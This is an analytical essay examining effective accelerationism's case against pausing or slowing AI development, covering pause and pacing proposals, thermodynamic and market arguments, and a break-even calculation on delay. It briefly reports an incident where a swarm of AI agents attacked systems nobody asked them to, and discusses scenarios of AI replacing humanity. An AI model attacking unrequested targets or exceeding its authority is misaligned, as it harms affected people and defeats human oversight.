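# The effective accelerationist case against pausing or slowing AI development

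## What effective accelerationism is and what it opposes

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its adherents want faster technological and economic growth, above all in AI, and oppose central restraint on it. On the other side, safety advocates think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want companies or governments to halt its development, slow it down, or make it conditional on safety. Many of them speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Accelerationists call them "doomers" or "decels". Fortune (2023) defined "decels" as people the movement sees as hindering progress.

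### Origin and name

The movement's best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who at first posted only as "Beff Jezos". He described its beginnings in a Twitter audio talk in February 2024, transcribed in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024). In 2021 he was at Google X, Google's lab for speculative projects, on work so secret that he saw little of his colleagues. He started joining audio conversations on Twitter at three in the morning to find like-minded people. They talked about how bleak everyone seemed in the second year of the pandemic and decided to respond with "a viral sort of culture of optimism". Verdon said another motive was that friends of friends in and around effective altruism had grown depressed about the future, and some had taken their own lives.

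That account is a founder's recollection, given three years later to a friendly audience. The written record starts in May 2022, when four pseudonymous authors published a first newsletter on the idea. On 10 July 2022, "Beff Jezos" and "bayeslord" published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which grounds the movement in thermodynamics and in the tendency of living matter to capture free energy, the part of a system's energy that is available to do work. Verdon was founding a hardware company at about that time and says thermodynamics was already on his mind.

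The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists came to see AI as one of the gravest dangers to humanity, and the *Notes* opposed the "anti-AGI factions" among them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* said drily that the movement may not be entirely sure what it supports, but it knows that it opposes AI safety and effective altruism.

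The word "accelerationism" is older than the movement. Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, wrote of technology and markets as one self-reinforcing system, technocapital, which humans do not control. Beff Jezos and bayeslord took from Land the view of capitalism as a form of intelligence, for which they credit him in a footnote. They also took the idea of a "technocapital singularity", the limit toward which they believe the process tends and whose arrival they want to hasten. They are more optimistic than Land, who never promised that the process would be good for people. Verdon also rejects Land's politics. Land went on to write for neoreaction, a current of thought hostile to democracy, and in the 2024 talk Verdon placed neoreactionaries on the "authoritarian right" and described his own camp as closer to libertarian. He objects to top-down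 control from either wing, meaning direction of society or technology by a central authority rather than adaptation through competition.

Verdon studied cosmology and black holes before working on quantum computing at Google. He then founded Extropic, which develops AI chips. On 1 December 2023, Forbes publicly identified him as Beff Jezos in Baker-White (2023), *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* Verdon confirmed it. He told Forbes that anyone who wants to create an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral. According to Studio Dirt, he also told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" whose online persona reflected what the algorithms amplify. Until then, readers of the movement's main texts could not know that Jezos, who helped write them, ran an AI hardware company.

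By then, Baker-White found, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had called Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", and several dozen other Silicon Valley figures had begun to align themselves with the movement, including Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Andreessen had published a manifesto in October 2023. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, the manifesto formalized a position that technology executives and Twitter accounts like Verdon's had already made popular. Some technology enthusiasts did not join the movement. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which would speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, rather than all technologies equally.

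### The proposals

Safety advocates have asked for several different things since 2023, and an argument that defeats one of them may leave another standing.

The simplest is a pause, meaning a halt to building AI systems above some level of capability, either for a set time or until conditions are met. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Work on existing systems could continue. The signatories wanted the halt to be "verifiable", but Fortune (2023) noted that month that they did not explain how anyone would verify it. If the labs refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, but the labs did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organised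 the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop them, because executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

The next proposal had a narrower target and no end date. On 22 October 2025 the same institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", and also "strong public buy-in", according to the full text in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of that issue. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists an unusual mix of signatories, including the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the right-wing strategist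 Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Less capable AI could still advance, but the signatories did not say who would enforce the prohibition or judge when a consensus exists. The statement is a clear case of the precautionary principle, the rule that an activity which may cause serious harm should be restrained even before the harm is proved. Accelerationists object to this principle because it puts the burden of proof on the builders.

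A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 would create the enforcer that the other proposals lack. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI systems until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence broadly, as any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Of all these proposals, it comes closest to the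 state control of AI that accelerationists warn about.

Unlike a pause, pacing, or a slowdown, lets development of the most advanced AI continue, but at a deliberately limited and usually coordinated speed. The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. This would not by itself stop any development, but it would make pacing possible if it were needed.

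Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed the statement and then went further. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for alarm. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps:

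- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
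- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei did not say how long the slowdown should last, though he thought that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. He did accept an upper limit, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours.

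Amodei, whose position e/acc opposes, accepts much of the accelerationist case. He holds that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and accelerationists regularly argue both points. He also says that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He disagrees with accelerationists about speed and oversight in 2026, so a reply to the 2023 letter does not address his position.

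The terms became firmer on 30 November, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined principles for a federal law while calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Under the key provisions quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block a release, or even a company's internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Anthropic would meanwhile try a 14-day wait. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reported that the company had also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

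Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial", but he was comparing it with the few months that usually separate American competitors. Lifland's numbers are medians from his group's own model, with wide uncertainty, so I would not rely on them heavily. Still, they suggest that these measures are mild compared with what Lifland wants, which is a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

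Pacing can still involve pausing, though, because a government that may block a training run can pause that particular model for as long as it judges the risk unacceptable. An objection to slow progress applies much more strongly to the Sanders–Casar bill than to Amodei's plan, while an objection to giving the state such a power applies to both. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice, and that opponents will therefore accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want. Verdon objects to the controls themselves as well as their aim. In the 2024 talk he spoke against making people register the processors that run AI, against government backdoors in hardware, and against limits on sharing open-source models.

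Both sides have something to gain, though this doesn't settle who is right. Andreessen's firm invests in technology, Verdon's company develops AI hardware, and Nvidia sells the chips. Nvidia's chief executive advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). As Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. The shares rose on news of the November delay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The former Trump official David Sacks suspected "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Verdon says much the same of safety researchers, who would benefit from a law requiring every company to employ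 some.

The accelerationist case against restraint consists of four arguments, and each can fail without bringing down the rest:

- Growth in intelligence and energy use follows from physics, and competitive markets steer it better than any central authority could.
- Delay kills, because AI would save lives that a slower world will lose.
- A pause would be futile, since rivals who ignored it would simply take the lead.
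- A pause that people could actually enforce would require so much surveillance and concentrated power that it would lead to tyranny.

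## The argument from physics and markets

Beff Jezos and bayeslord wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* as a string of bullet points, which by their own account they put together quickly. In order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. When an outside source feeds energy into matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy (loosely, disorder). Jezos and bayeslord call this dissipative adaptation and credit the physicist Jeremy England.
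2. Life is a case of this process. So are evolution, which rewards matter that copies itself well, intelligence, which finds patterns that help a living thing gather resources, and capitalism, which moves resources toward the organisations that use them best.
3. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations, and favours them exponentially.
4. Competition among many different players keeps the process adapting. Top-down control suppresses the differences between them, and cannot steer so complex a system anyway.
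5. So people should help the process along and not resist it.

### The physics

Jezos and bayeslord derive dissipative adaptation from a "Jarzynski-Crooks" theorem. The result that matters here is the fluctuation theorem, which Gavin Crooks, then at Berkeley, proved in 1999. It covers a system whose surroundings stay at a constant temperature while something outside pushes on it. Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, gives the example of a gas in a cylinder, which a piston compresses. The theorem is

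P(forward, σ) / P(reverse, −σ) = e^σ

where σ is the entropy produced, in units of Boltzmann's constant. The top of the fraction is the probability that the compression produces an amount σ of entropy. The bottom is the probability that the same process in reverse, with the piston drawing back at the same rate, uses up exactly that amount.

If σ = 5, the process is about 148 times more likely than its exact reversal, since e^5 is about 148. At σ = 10 the ratio is about 22,000, and any visible process produces vastly more entropy than that. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an online critique of the *Notes*, gives the example of a game of billiards. Once friction has stopped the balls, the shot could run backward only if the atoms of the cloth returned their heat to the balls as a push in exactly the right direction.

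All of this compares a process with its own reversal, so it does not show which of two different futures is more likely. Suppose a system can move to state A, producing 5 units of entropy, or to state B, producing 2. By the theorem, the move to A is 148 times more likely than its reversal, and the move to B is about 7 times more likely than its own. If the reversal probabilities are 0.1% for A and 10% for B, the system has about a 15% chance of reaching A and a 74% chance of reaching B. It will usually end up in the state that produces less entropy, without violating the theorem. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, makes the same point and credits it to an anonymous referee. A path along which matter absorbs work is more likely than the same path backward, but not necessarily more likely than "completely different routes" from the same start.

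England's group did try to compare different futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, the work that the *Notes* cite, divide Crooks's ratio for one outcome by his ratio for another. They find that an outcome is likelier, other things being equal, if

- more microscopic arrangements of the matter count as that outcome;
- the system could more easily go back from it to the start, because low barriers make travel easier in both directions;
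- the system releases more heat on the way there;
- the amount of heat varies less from one path to another.

The third item is the tendency that Jezos and bayeslord need, and it does exist. Perunov and colleagues give an example in which the exponential advantage holds between two different futures. A particle sits in the middle of three positions, with equal barriers to the left and right. They make the left-hand barrier and position oscillate together, so that the chance of returning to the middle stays the same from both sides. If a hop to the left then releases 5 units of entropy and a hop to the right releases none, the left hop is 148 times as likely at the best moment of the cycle, and about 27 times as likely on average.

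But the physicists had to contrive the example so that everything else was equal. In general, they write, one would need the reversal probabilities, which take complete knowledge of how the system can change to find, so "we may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation". They also warn that extremely improbable paths can dominate the averages, though they avoid this problem by counting only the likely ones. The *Notes* keep the word "exponentially" but omit the other three items on the list.

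Simulations give the idea some support. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* described two of them in 2017. In one, Jordan Horowitz and England simulated a soup of 25 chemicals in which outside energy sources boosted some of the reactions. The soup often settled into equilibrium, but it reached rare states of extreme driving, in the 99th percentile of what was possible, four times more often than expected. In the other, Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England simulated particles that rearranged their bonds until they absorbed more energy from a driving frequency. But Marsh also cites a result by the same three researchers in which the final states absorbed less work than the states before them.

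Other scientists differed over how much this has to do with life. Sara Walker, who studies life's origins, told Quanta Magazine that England's thesis was "necessary but not sufficient" because it leaves out how living things process information. Eugene Shakhnovich, a Harvard chemist who had supervised England as an undergraduate, called any claims about biology "pure and shameless speculations". England said he was not claiming to know where life came from. Given his caution about the origin of life, his equations can hardly support a conclusion about capitalism.

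England has also rejected the general rule that the *Notes* attribute to the universe. In the 2020 podcast episode *Jeremy England on Biology, Thermodynamics, and the Bible*, the physicist Sean Carroll asked him what rule requires a system to absorb energy as fast as possible. England replied that "there is no such rule" and that it depends on the system. He said his group had studied some systems that absorb a lot of energy at first, jump around, and then settle into a state that absorbs less. In 2015 he had similarly written that the likeliest outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", in a passage that a commenter quotes under *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*.

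England seems never to have commented publicly on e/acc. He did tell Carroll that he wanted to avoid people using his work "to push in a direction" that did not interest him, by which he meant readers who took it as a refutation of the Bible. England is an Orthodox rabbi as well as a physicist, and, according to the Jewish Review of Books' *Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life*, he had objected in print when a Dan Brown novel misunderstood what his research implied for religion.

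### From the laboratory to the universe

The third premise extends the tendency to the universe as a whole, where England's formula no longer applies. The formula assumes an outside source that does work on the system. Sunlight does this for the Earth, but as far as anyone knows, nothing does it for the universe. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* adds that even on Earth, life makes little difference to how much energy is dissipated. A tree uses some of the sunlight it absorbs but eventually gives it all off as heat, and bare soil would also have turned that light into heat. Mercury, which has no life, receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy as the Earth does.

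One commenter objected that this picks the wrong boundary. If we draw the box around a patch of air a hundred metres up, most sunlight passes through it, and anything that could catch the light there would have an advantage. The objection seems fair, and it may be the best way to defend the theory as an account of how life gets started. But it makes the theory very local, and Jezos and bayeslord want a forecast for civilisation.

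At the largest scale, entropy is a poor guide to where life is going because black holes account for so much of it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* calculates that *E. coli* would need 223 generations of doubling to match the entropy of the stars alone, and by then the colony would weigh about as much as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. Throwing the nutrients into a black hole would produce far more entropy than feeding them to bacteria. In the comments, the critic imagines a civilisation that uses the Milky Way's entire energy output and nudges one black hole aside to stop it merging with another. This would avert more entropy than the civilisation produces in three trillion years.

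### From "is" to "ought"

Jezos and bayeslord conclude that people should follow what they call the "will of the universe". Even if the universe did favour growing civilisations, that conclusion would not hold, because what tends to happen does not by itself determine what people should do. Philosophers usually trace this objection to David Hume. The online critique points out that infant death was also common in nature, and people did not accept it. A commenter under the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem.

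The obvious way to repair the argument is to add a value. Jezos and bayeslord call life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" that we should maintain, and someone who agrees can treat the physics as advice on how to maintain it. The argument is then valid in form, but its moral force comes entirely from the added value, which most safety advocates share. They think that building superintelligence too quickly risks losing life and intelligence altogether. The disagreement is therefore about how risky one technology is, which thermodynamics cannot settle.

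Also, if physics guarantees acceleration, a pause can't threaten it, so it is unclear why anyone needs to campaign for it. The critique compares this to gravity, which a person thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey.

The best answer on e/acc's behalf is that the tendency is statistical and slow. Jezos and bayeslord write that control fails "on sufficiently long timescales", when adaptive societies start to outperform static ones. In the meantime a government could hold AI back for years, greatly harming the people alive then, and a movement that argues against this is one way a society adapts. This answer is coherent and explains why accelerationists bother to argue, but it concedes that physics does not make a pause futile. If a pause can work for years, whether it fails depends on things like what rival countries do. We can also infer little from a trend that plays out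 over centuries about the six-month halt that the 2023 letter asked for. A civilisation that waited six months would still reach the same future, so the case for hurrying has to rest on what people lose in the meantime.

### Competition and control

The market half of the argument is stronger than the physics half and doesn't need thermodynamics. Jezos and bayeslord base it on what the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their version, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, a measure of how widely its members differ.

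If two groups of equal size grow at 1% and 5% a year, their average growth rate is 3%. After a year the faster group makes up about 51% of the total, so the average rises to about 3.04%. That gain of 0.04 percentage points is approximately the variance in growth rates (0.02 squared, or 0.0004). If both groups had grown at 3%, the average would not have changed. After a century the faster group makes up about 98% of the total, average growth is about 4.9%, and further improvement has to come from new variation. This is why Jezos and bayeslord want to keep markets varied, and why they think heavy regulation slows progress by making everyone do the same thing.

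Fitness in this theorem, though, means growth, not welfare. The arithmetic is the same whether the faster-growing group is a better vaccine maker, a tumour or a company that grows quickly because other people bear the harm from its pollution. The example also assumes that each group keeps its growth rate and that one group's failure doesn't affect the other. Selection improves a population by letting the failures die out, which is acceptable when the population is a city's restaurants. But if one member's failure could destroy the whole population, more variance also means more chances of that happening, with nobody left to learn from the mistake. Safety advocates fear that advanced AI is like this. Accelerationists mostly deny it, and Fisher's theorem supports neither view.

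Jezos and bayeslord have several reasons for thinking that central controllers would do worse than a market:

- Controllers see only part of what is going on, and information degrades as it travels up a hierarchy.
- Their models are crude. They can foresee the first or second consequence of a new rule, while society is chaotic and keeps changing.
- Total surveillance would not rescue them, because they would still have to squeeze what they saw into models that humans can understand.
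- A hierarchy has single points of failure, so if the people at the top become corrupt, everything below them suffers.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a clearer version of this case in 1945, which Andreessen later cited in his manifesto. Hayek's knowledge problem is that a planner needs local facts that are scattered among millions of people and change before anyone could collect them. Prices make it unnecessary to collect these facts. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without having to know why.

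This is a very good argument against running an economy from the centre, but limiting one activity is different. A government that bans lead in petrol does not need to know how much petrol each driver wants, and Hayek himself thought restrictions on poisonous substances were compatible with competition. Prices also reflect only the costs that buyers or sellers bear, so the price of an AI subscription doesn't reflect a small chance of a catastrophe for everyone else.

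How serious the knowledge problem is depends on the proposal. A halt above some level of capability requires relatively little of the regulator, although nobody can know which discoveries it would delay. Federal approval for each advanced system, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, requires much more, because officials would have to judge systems that even their builders may not fully understand. The worry about corruption at the top applies to any agency with the power to refuse permission.

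If society is too chaotic for a regulator to foresee the effects of a rule, a company can hardly foresee the effects of releasing a powerful new kind of intelligence. An accelerationist can reply that markets don't need foresight, since companies try many things and drop whatever fails. That works as long as mistakes are small enough to notice and reverse, so the reply depends on how dangerous AI is.

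### What comes after humans

The *Notes* also differ from ordinary enthusiasm for markets in the premise that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Jezos and bayeslord write that some of the movement, Jezos included, are "post-humanists". They first argue on practical grounds that most free energy lies beyond the Earth and that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach it. They then compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, and add that humans would never have existed if every species among our ancestors had feared its own offshoots.

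Jezos and bayeslord also address the worry that the successors might be "zombies", very capable machines with no inner experience. They say there is no need for concern, because unconscious intelligences would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" and conscious ones would outcompete them. They posit that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.

Effective accelerationists offer no evidence that thermodynamics favours conscious minds. Evolution did produce conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness was useful, or at least an efficient way to achieve something useful. But it may not be the only way, especially for machines, which engineers design completely differently. Even Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, which is sympathetic to the movement, says that we will need new physics to understand how life and consciousness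 emerge. If so, it is too early to say that thermodynamics favours consciousness.

Critics have read the posthuman premise as acceptance that AI will replace humanity. In December 2023, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Verdon supports actions he thinks would probably kill everyone, and regards that outcome as good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, wasn't sure what he and Verdon would debate, because he thought they expected the same outcome, which he considered terrible and Verdon approved of.

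That goes further than the *Notes*, which nowhere predicts or welcomes the killing of humans. One online commenter, who identifies with neither camp, replied that a person can welcome non-biological minds without welcoming a massacre. On this reading, e/acc expects AI to turn out well by default, because killing humanity would hurt the economy and leave less consciousness in the world, so AIs that had developed in a market would not do it. Verdon and Yudkowsky would then disagree about the facts after all, mainly about whether very intelligent systems tend to care about other minds or whether, as Yudkowsky and many safety researchers hold, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

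The rest of the *Notes* does little to support the hopeful answer. In the argument from competition, the systems that gather resources and multiply most effectively win, whether or not they are kind. The online critique of the physics also points out that there is no guarantee that the best self-replicator is us "and not a mindless paperclipper", a reference to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. And if greater intelligence wins out, as Jezos and bayeslord say it will, humans would be at a disadvantage once machines were smarter.

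Most people who use the label may not accept any of this. Mowshowitz wrote that, according to surveys, "perhaps roughly 15%" of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed the position he attributed to Verdon. He did not say who was surveyed or what they were asked, so the number is only a rough indication. If it is about right, the large majority want growth because they expect it to benefit people, and would presumably want to stop if they came to think it wouldn't.

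## The argument that delay costs lives

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argues for speed on behalf of ordinary people, and he needs neither thermodynamics nor machine successors to do it. He posted the manifesto on his firm's website on 16 October 2023. Most of it is a long run of short statements beginning "We believe", and the ones that bear on AI fit together roughly like this:

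1. Everything good comes from growth. A society that stops growing turns to infighting, decays and eventually dies.
2. Growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going.
3. AI is a "universal problem solver". It could find new cures and prevent common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire".
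4. Slowing AI down will therefore cost lives, and the deaths that it would have prevented are "a form of murder".

Instead of endnotes, Andreessen lists his "patron saints", starting with the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord. He also lists Nick Land and borrows Land's idea of technocapital, but insists that technocapital serves people.

The first two steps are overstated, though someone could accept weaker versions and still want to slow AI down. The third is a forecast that may well be right. The fourth is the weak step, because AI could also kill people, and Andreessen doesn't estimate how likely that is. In "Why AI Will Save the World", published four months before the manifesto, he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", since AI is code that people own and control. (The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a rebuttal to that essay, "Contra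 Marc Andreessen on AI".) If the danger is zero, any delay is a pure loss, but owning code does not guarantee control over it, as the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face showed.

Calling delay "murder" adds little to the argument. Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to save them, and anyone who doesn't would also have to condemn an investor who funds a games company instead of a malaria vaccine. The rest of the argument is a claim about how many people would die because of delay.

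Andreessen has been very active in politics, although he calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". When the manifesto came out, Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, was listening to his views, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). In July 2024 he and his co-founder Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump. AI was not the only reason. The encyclopedia article cites a New York Times report that Joe Biden's proposed minimum income tax on billionaires led Andreessen to switch. In August 2025 their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fundraising network with more than $100 million in initial commitments. It backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI and campaigns against those who don't. Its first target was Alex Bores,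 a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill. As recently as 1 January 2026, the firm reissued a conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto.

### Who gains from new technology

Andreessen argues that progress benefits everyone, citing the Yale economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it creates. He concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

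Nordhaus studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and estimated how much of the gain from new technology had gone into extra profits and how much into lower prices. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) reports his estimate that innovators kept 2.2% of the total surplus, which is roughly the value of innovations to society above the cost of producing them. If a new process makes a bicycle $100 cheaper to build, the inventor keeps about $2.20 on average, and most of the rest eventually reaches buyers as competitors copy the process.

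Nordhaus's 2% figure is an average for a whole economy over half a century, so it doesn't show what share of the gains a particular AI company will keep. More importantly, Nordhaus divided up the gains from innovation and did not subtract harm to bystanders. A company may bear only a small part of that harm, just as it keeps only a small part of the benefit. If an AI system caused a worldwide catastrophe, the company's shareholders could lose no more than their investment, plus whatever they lost along with everyone else. Markets may therefore provide too little reward for useful inventions and too little penalty for dangerous ones. So although the 2% figure is a good reason to subsidise useful research, it does little to justify leaving dangerous research unrestricted.

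### Nuclear power and the precautionary principle

Andreessen's main historical example is nuclear power. He writes that people invented the precautionary principle to keep civilian nuclear power from spreading. He considers this perhaps the West's worst mistake in his lifetime.

Andreessen's history of the precautionary principle is mostly wrong. Legal scholars usually trace the principle to West German environmental law of the early 1970s, where it guided policy on air pollution. Governments later applied it to pollution in the North Sea, and in 1992 they wrote a version into the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. The United States still gets about a fifth of its electricity from nuclear reactors, so Andreessen is also wrong that it "effectively" outlawed fission. American utilities were cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because demand for electricity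 was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs were rising. Stricter safety rules did contribute to those costs, so he is partly right.

Nuclear power is a good example of how precaution can cause deaths. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even with Chernobyl included, so countries that burned coal because they feared reactors probably lost many lives. People easily overlook those deaths because nobody can name the victims.

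However, a reactor accident leaves most of the world unharmed and able to learn from it. Liron Shapira thinks accelerationists are making the wrong comparison (*I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*, 2025). Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, debated Jezos and bayeslord in September 2023 and republished the recording two years later. In his summary, they believe faster technology is always the best bet for humanity and treat doom from superintelligence as "an illegal exception to the rule". Shapira describes himself as "e/acc at heart" but thinks superintelligence is that exception.

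The rule comes from experience with technologies Andreessen lists, such as vaccines, electric light and air conditioning, none of which could make its own plans. The historical record also couldn't include a technology that had killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to write it. Past progress is therefore weak evidence about extinction, though it is decent evidence that people exaggerate ordinary dangers.

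### How much safety a delay has to buy

A simple calculation makes it clearer what the two sides disagree about. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose AI would prevent d deaths a year, a delay lasts t years, and the delay lowers the chance that AI kills all N people by Δp. The delay breaks even when

Δp = d·t / N

About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so that is an upper bound on d. With N = 8.2 billion, the results are:

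| Length of delay | What AI would prevent | Break-even fall in risk (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | every death | 0.73 |
| 1 year | a tenth of deaths | 0.07 |
| 5 months | every death | 0.30 |
| 10 years | every death | 7.3 |

Lifland estimates that Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting rule would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by up to five months. The ten-year row is closer to what Lifland wants, since he thinks it would take "many years" of slowdown to make the risk very small.

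The formula counts every life equally and assumes that AI starts preventing deaths at the full rate as soon as it arrives. Counting years of life instead could change the result a lot. If AI gave the people it saved another ten years each, while extinction took forty years from the average person, the break-even point would fall to a quarter of the figures above. If AI cured ageing, people who died because of a delay and people killed by extinction would both lose centuries of life, and counting lives would be about right.

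Critics in the press have mostly questioned whether a slowdown would delay medical AI. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and 404 Media accused Andreessen of fighting a strawman. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said the medical case would have been "a powerful argument" if he had stopped there and not added a list of enemies that includes "sustainability" and "tech ethics". Few people oppose medical AI, but the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have halted the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its purpose, and general-purpose models can help medical researchers too. A pause would therefore lead to some deaths, though only those that the more powerful models would have prevented and the permitted ones could not.

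A delay also can't remove more risk than there is. If AI would prevent every death, someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% should reject a one-year delay, no matter how well safety researchers used the time. At 20%, they should accept the delay if a year's work would remove even a twentieth of the risk. Andreessen's conclusion therefore depends much more on his confidence that AI is harmless than on his hopes for medicine.

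McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it would expose humanity to them for longer. If those risks carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a one-year delay would have to lower AI risk by a further 0.1 percentage points to compensate. McAleese also mentions a hardware overhang, in which chips keep improving during a pause and developers advance rapidly when it ends. If that raised AI risk overall, a pause of any length would do harm.

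### Bostrom on speed and safety

If future generations count, the case for safety becomes much stronger. Andreessen hopes that the human population will reach 50 billion or more. Adding 50 billion future people to N cuts the first break-even figure in the table from 0.73 to 0.10 points, and some philosophers have far larger populations in mind. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that every second of delay in colonising space forfeits an enormous number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay loses only a small fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

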